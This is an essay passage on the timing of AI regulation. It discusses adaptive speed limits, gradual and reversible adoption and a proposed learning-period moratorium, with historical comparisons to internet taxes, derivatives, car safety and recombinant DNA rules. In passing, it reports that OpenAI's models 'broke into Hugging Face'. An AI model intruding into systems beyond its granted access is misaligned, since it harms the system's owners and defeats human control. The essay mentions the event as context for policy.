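People who disagree about much else also support preparing early. In 2026, according to a Cato Institute podcast, hundreds of economists, AI researchers and industry figures, including Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen, signed a statement that policymakers "must act now" to understand AI's economic effects while building guardrails and institutions.

### Learning by using the technology

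In the example, officials learn just by waiting. But some facts about a technology emerge only when people use it, and a strict early rule would prevent that learning. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning. In the model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology, cannot reverse the decision, and may gain more from success or suffer less from failure than the public does.

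Their solution is an adaptive speed limit, in which officials cap how far the technology may grow in each period and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. They prove that in their model no other policy gives the public a better worst case, whatever the company privately knows. Of the policies that achieve this worst case, it is also the only one that officials would have no reason to abandon later. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, likewise find that society should adopt a risky new technology gradually. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

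Officials must be able to change a speed limit often, which a four-year rulemaking does not allow. Koh and Sanguanmoo also do not say where the limit should be or who should enforce it. They do not advocate early bans, and they say the 2023 open letter asking for a pause in training the largest models was premature, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. They published that judgment a month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

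Another option is to find ways to make AI adoption easier to reverse, as the economist Joshua Gans recommends in a commentary (Gans (2024)). For instance, a hospital that keeps its old system running can switch off a faulty AI tool the same day. Being able to reverse adoption makes it less risky to wait for better rules, but it doesn't help with model weights that have been copied.

Climate policy raises the same question, and *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) concludes that waiting can be best when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly. Early action is better when learning is slow and a tipping point may come soon. Frontier AI looks more like the second case because its capabilities are growing quickly and have become hard to measure.

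### Past cases

*How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer, 2025) proposed to a House working group that Congress deliberately delay AI regulation, a month before the House voted for its ten-year ban. The delay would require legislation, and in September Thierer urged Congress "to act promptly".

His precedent is the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, according to the R Street Institute's *AI laws could stifle innovation, but broad preemption would be 'reckless'*. The act barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access and online sales for three years. Online business flourished, though it had many other advantages. Congress kept renewing the ban and in 2016 made the part on internet access permanent, so a short learning period can last long after it has served its purpose. If the ban was a mistake, the harm was some lost state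 revenue. Many everyday uses of AI resemble this case, because a state that regulates them late can still correct most of the harm.

In 2000 Congress exempted most privately traded derivatives (contracts whose value depends on some other asset or event) from federal and state regulation. The insurer AIG sold so much protection through such contracts that the government had to rescue it in 2008. The official inquiry called the law a key turning point on the way to the financial crisis. Frontier AI resembles derivatives in that a few companies hold most of the information and one failure can spread to others. But regulators had decades of experience with finance, and the head of one agency had asked in 1998 whether these contracts needed rules. Officials know less about what rules for AI should contain.

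Cars are a case of late regulation that worked. Congress passed a national safety law in 1966, when crashes were killing about 50,000 Americans a year and the carmakers were among the country's most powerful companies. The requirements that followed, often over stiff opposition, led to airbags and antilock brakes, according to *Regulate or Compete?*. A strong industry can therefore lose the race that Callander describes and still delay regulation. Regulators first considered requiring automatic protection such as airbags in 1969, but front airbags became mandatory in all new cars only in the late 1990s. Ordinary AI errors resemble car crashes, since each hurts a few people and engineers can learn from it, but they would not have that chance after a single catastrophic failure.

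Rules adopted early can be loosened later, as happened with genetic engineering. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause on some experiments that combined DNA from different species. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued strict guidelines for the research it funded, and it began relaxing them in 1978 as evidence suggested the risks were smaller than scientists had feared. The agency could do this quickly because the guidelines were conditions on its own grants, not a law for everyone. Biologists could also test the main fear directly, by checking whether altered bacteria survived outside the laboratory. AI developers have no comparably simple test, and private companies, not federal grants, pay for the largest models.
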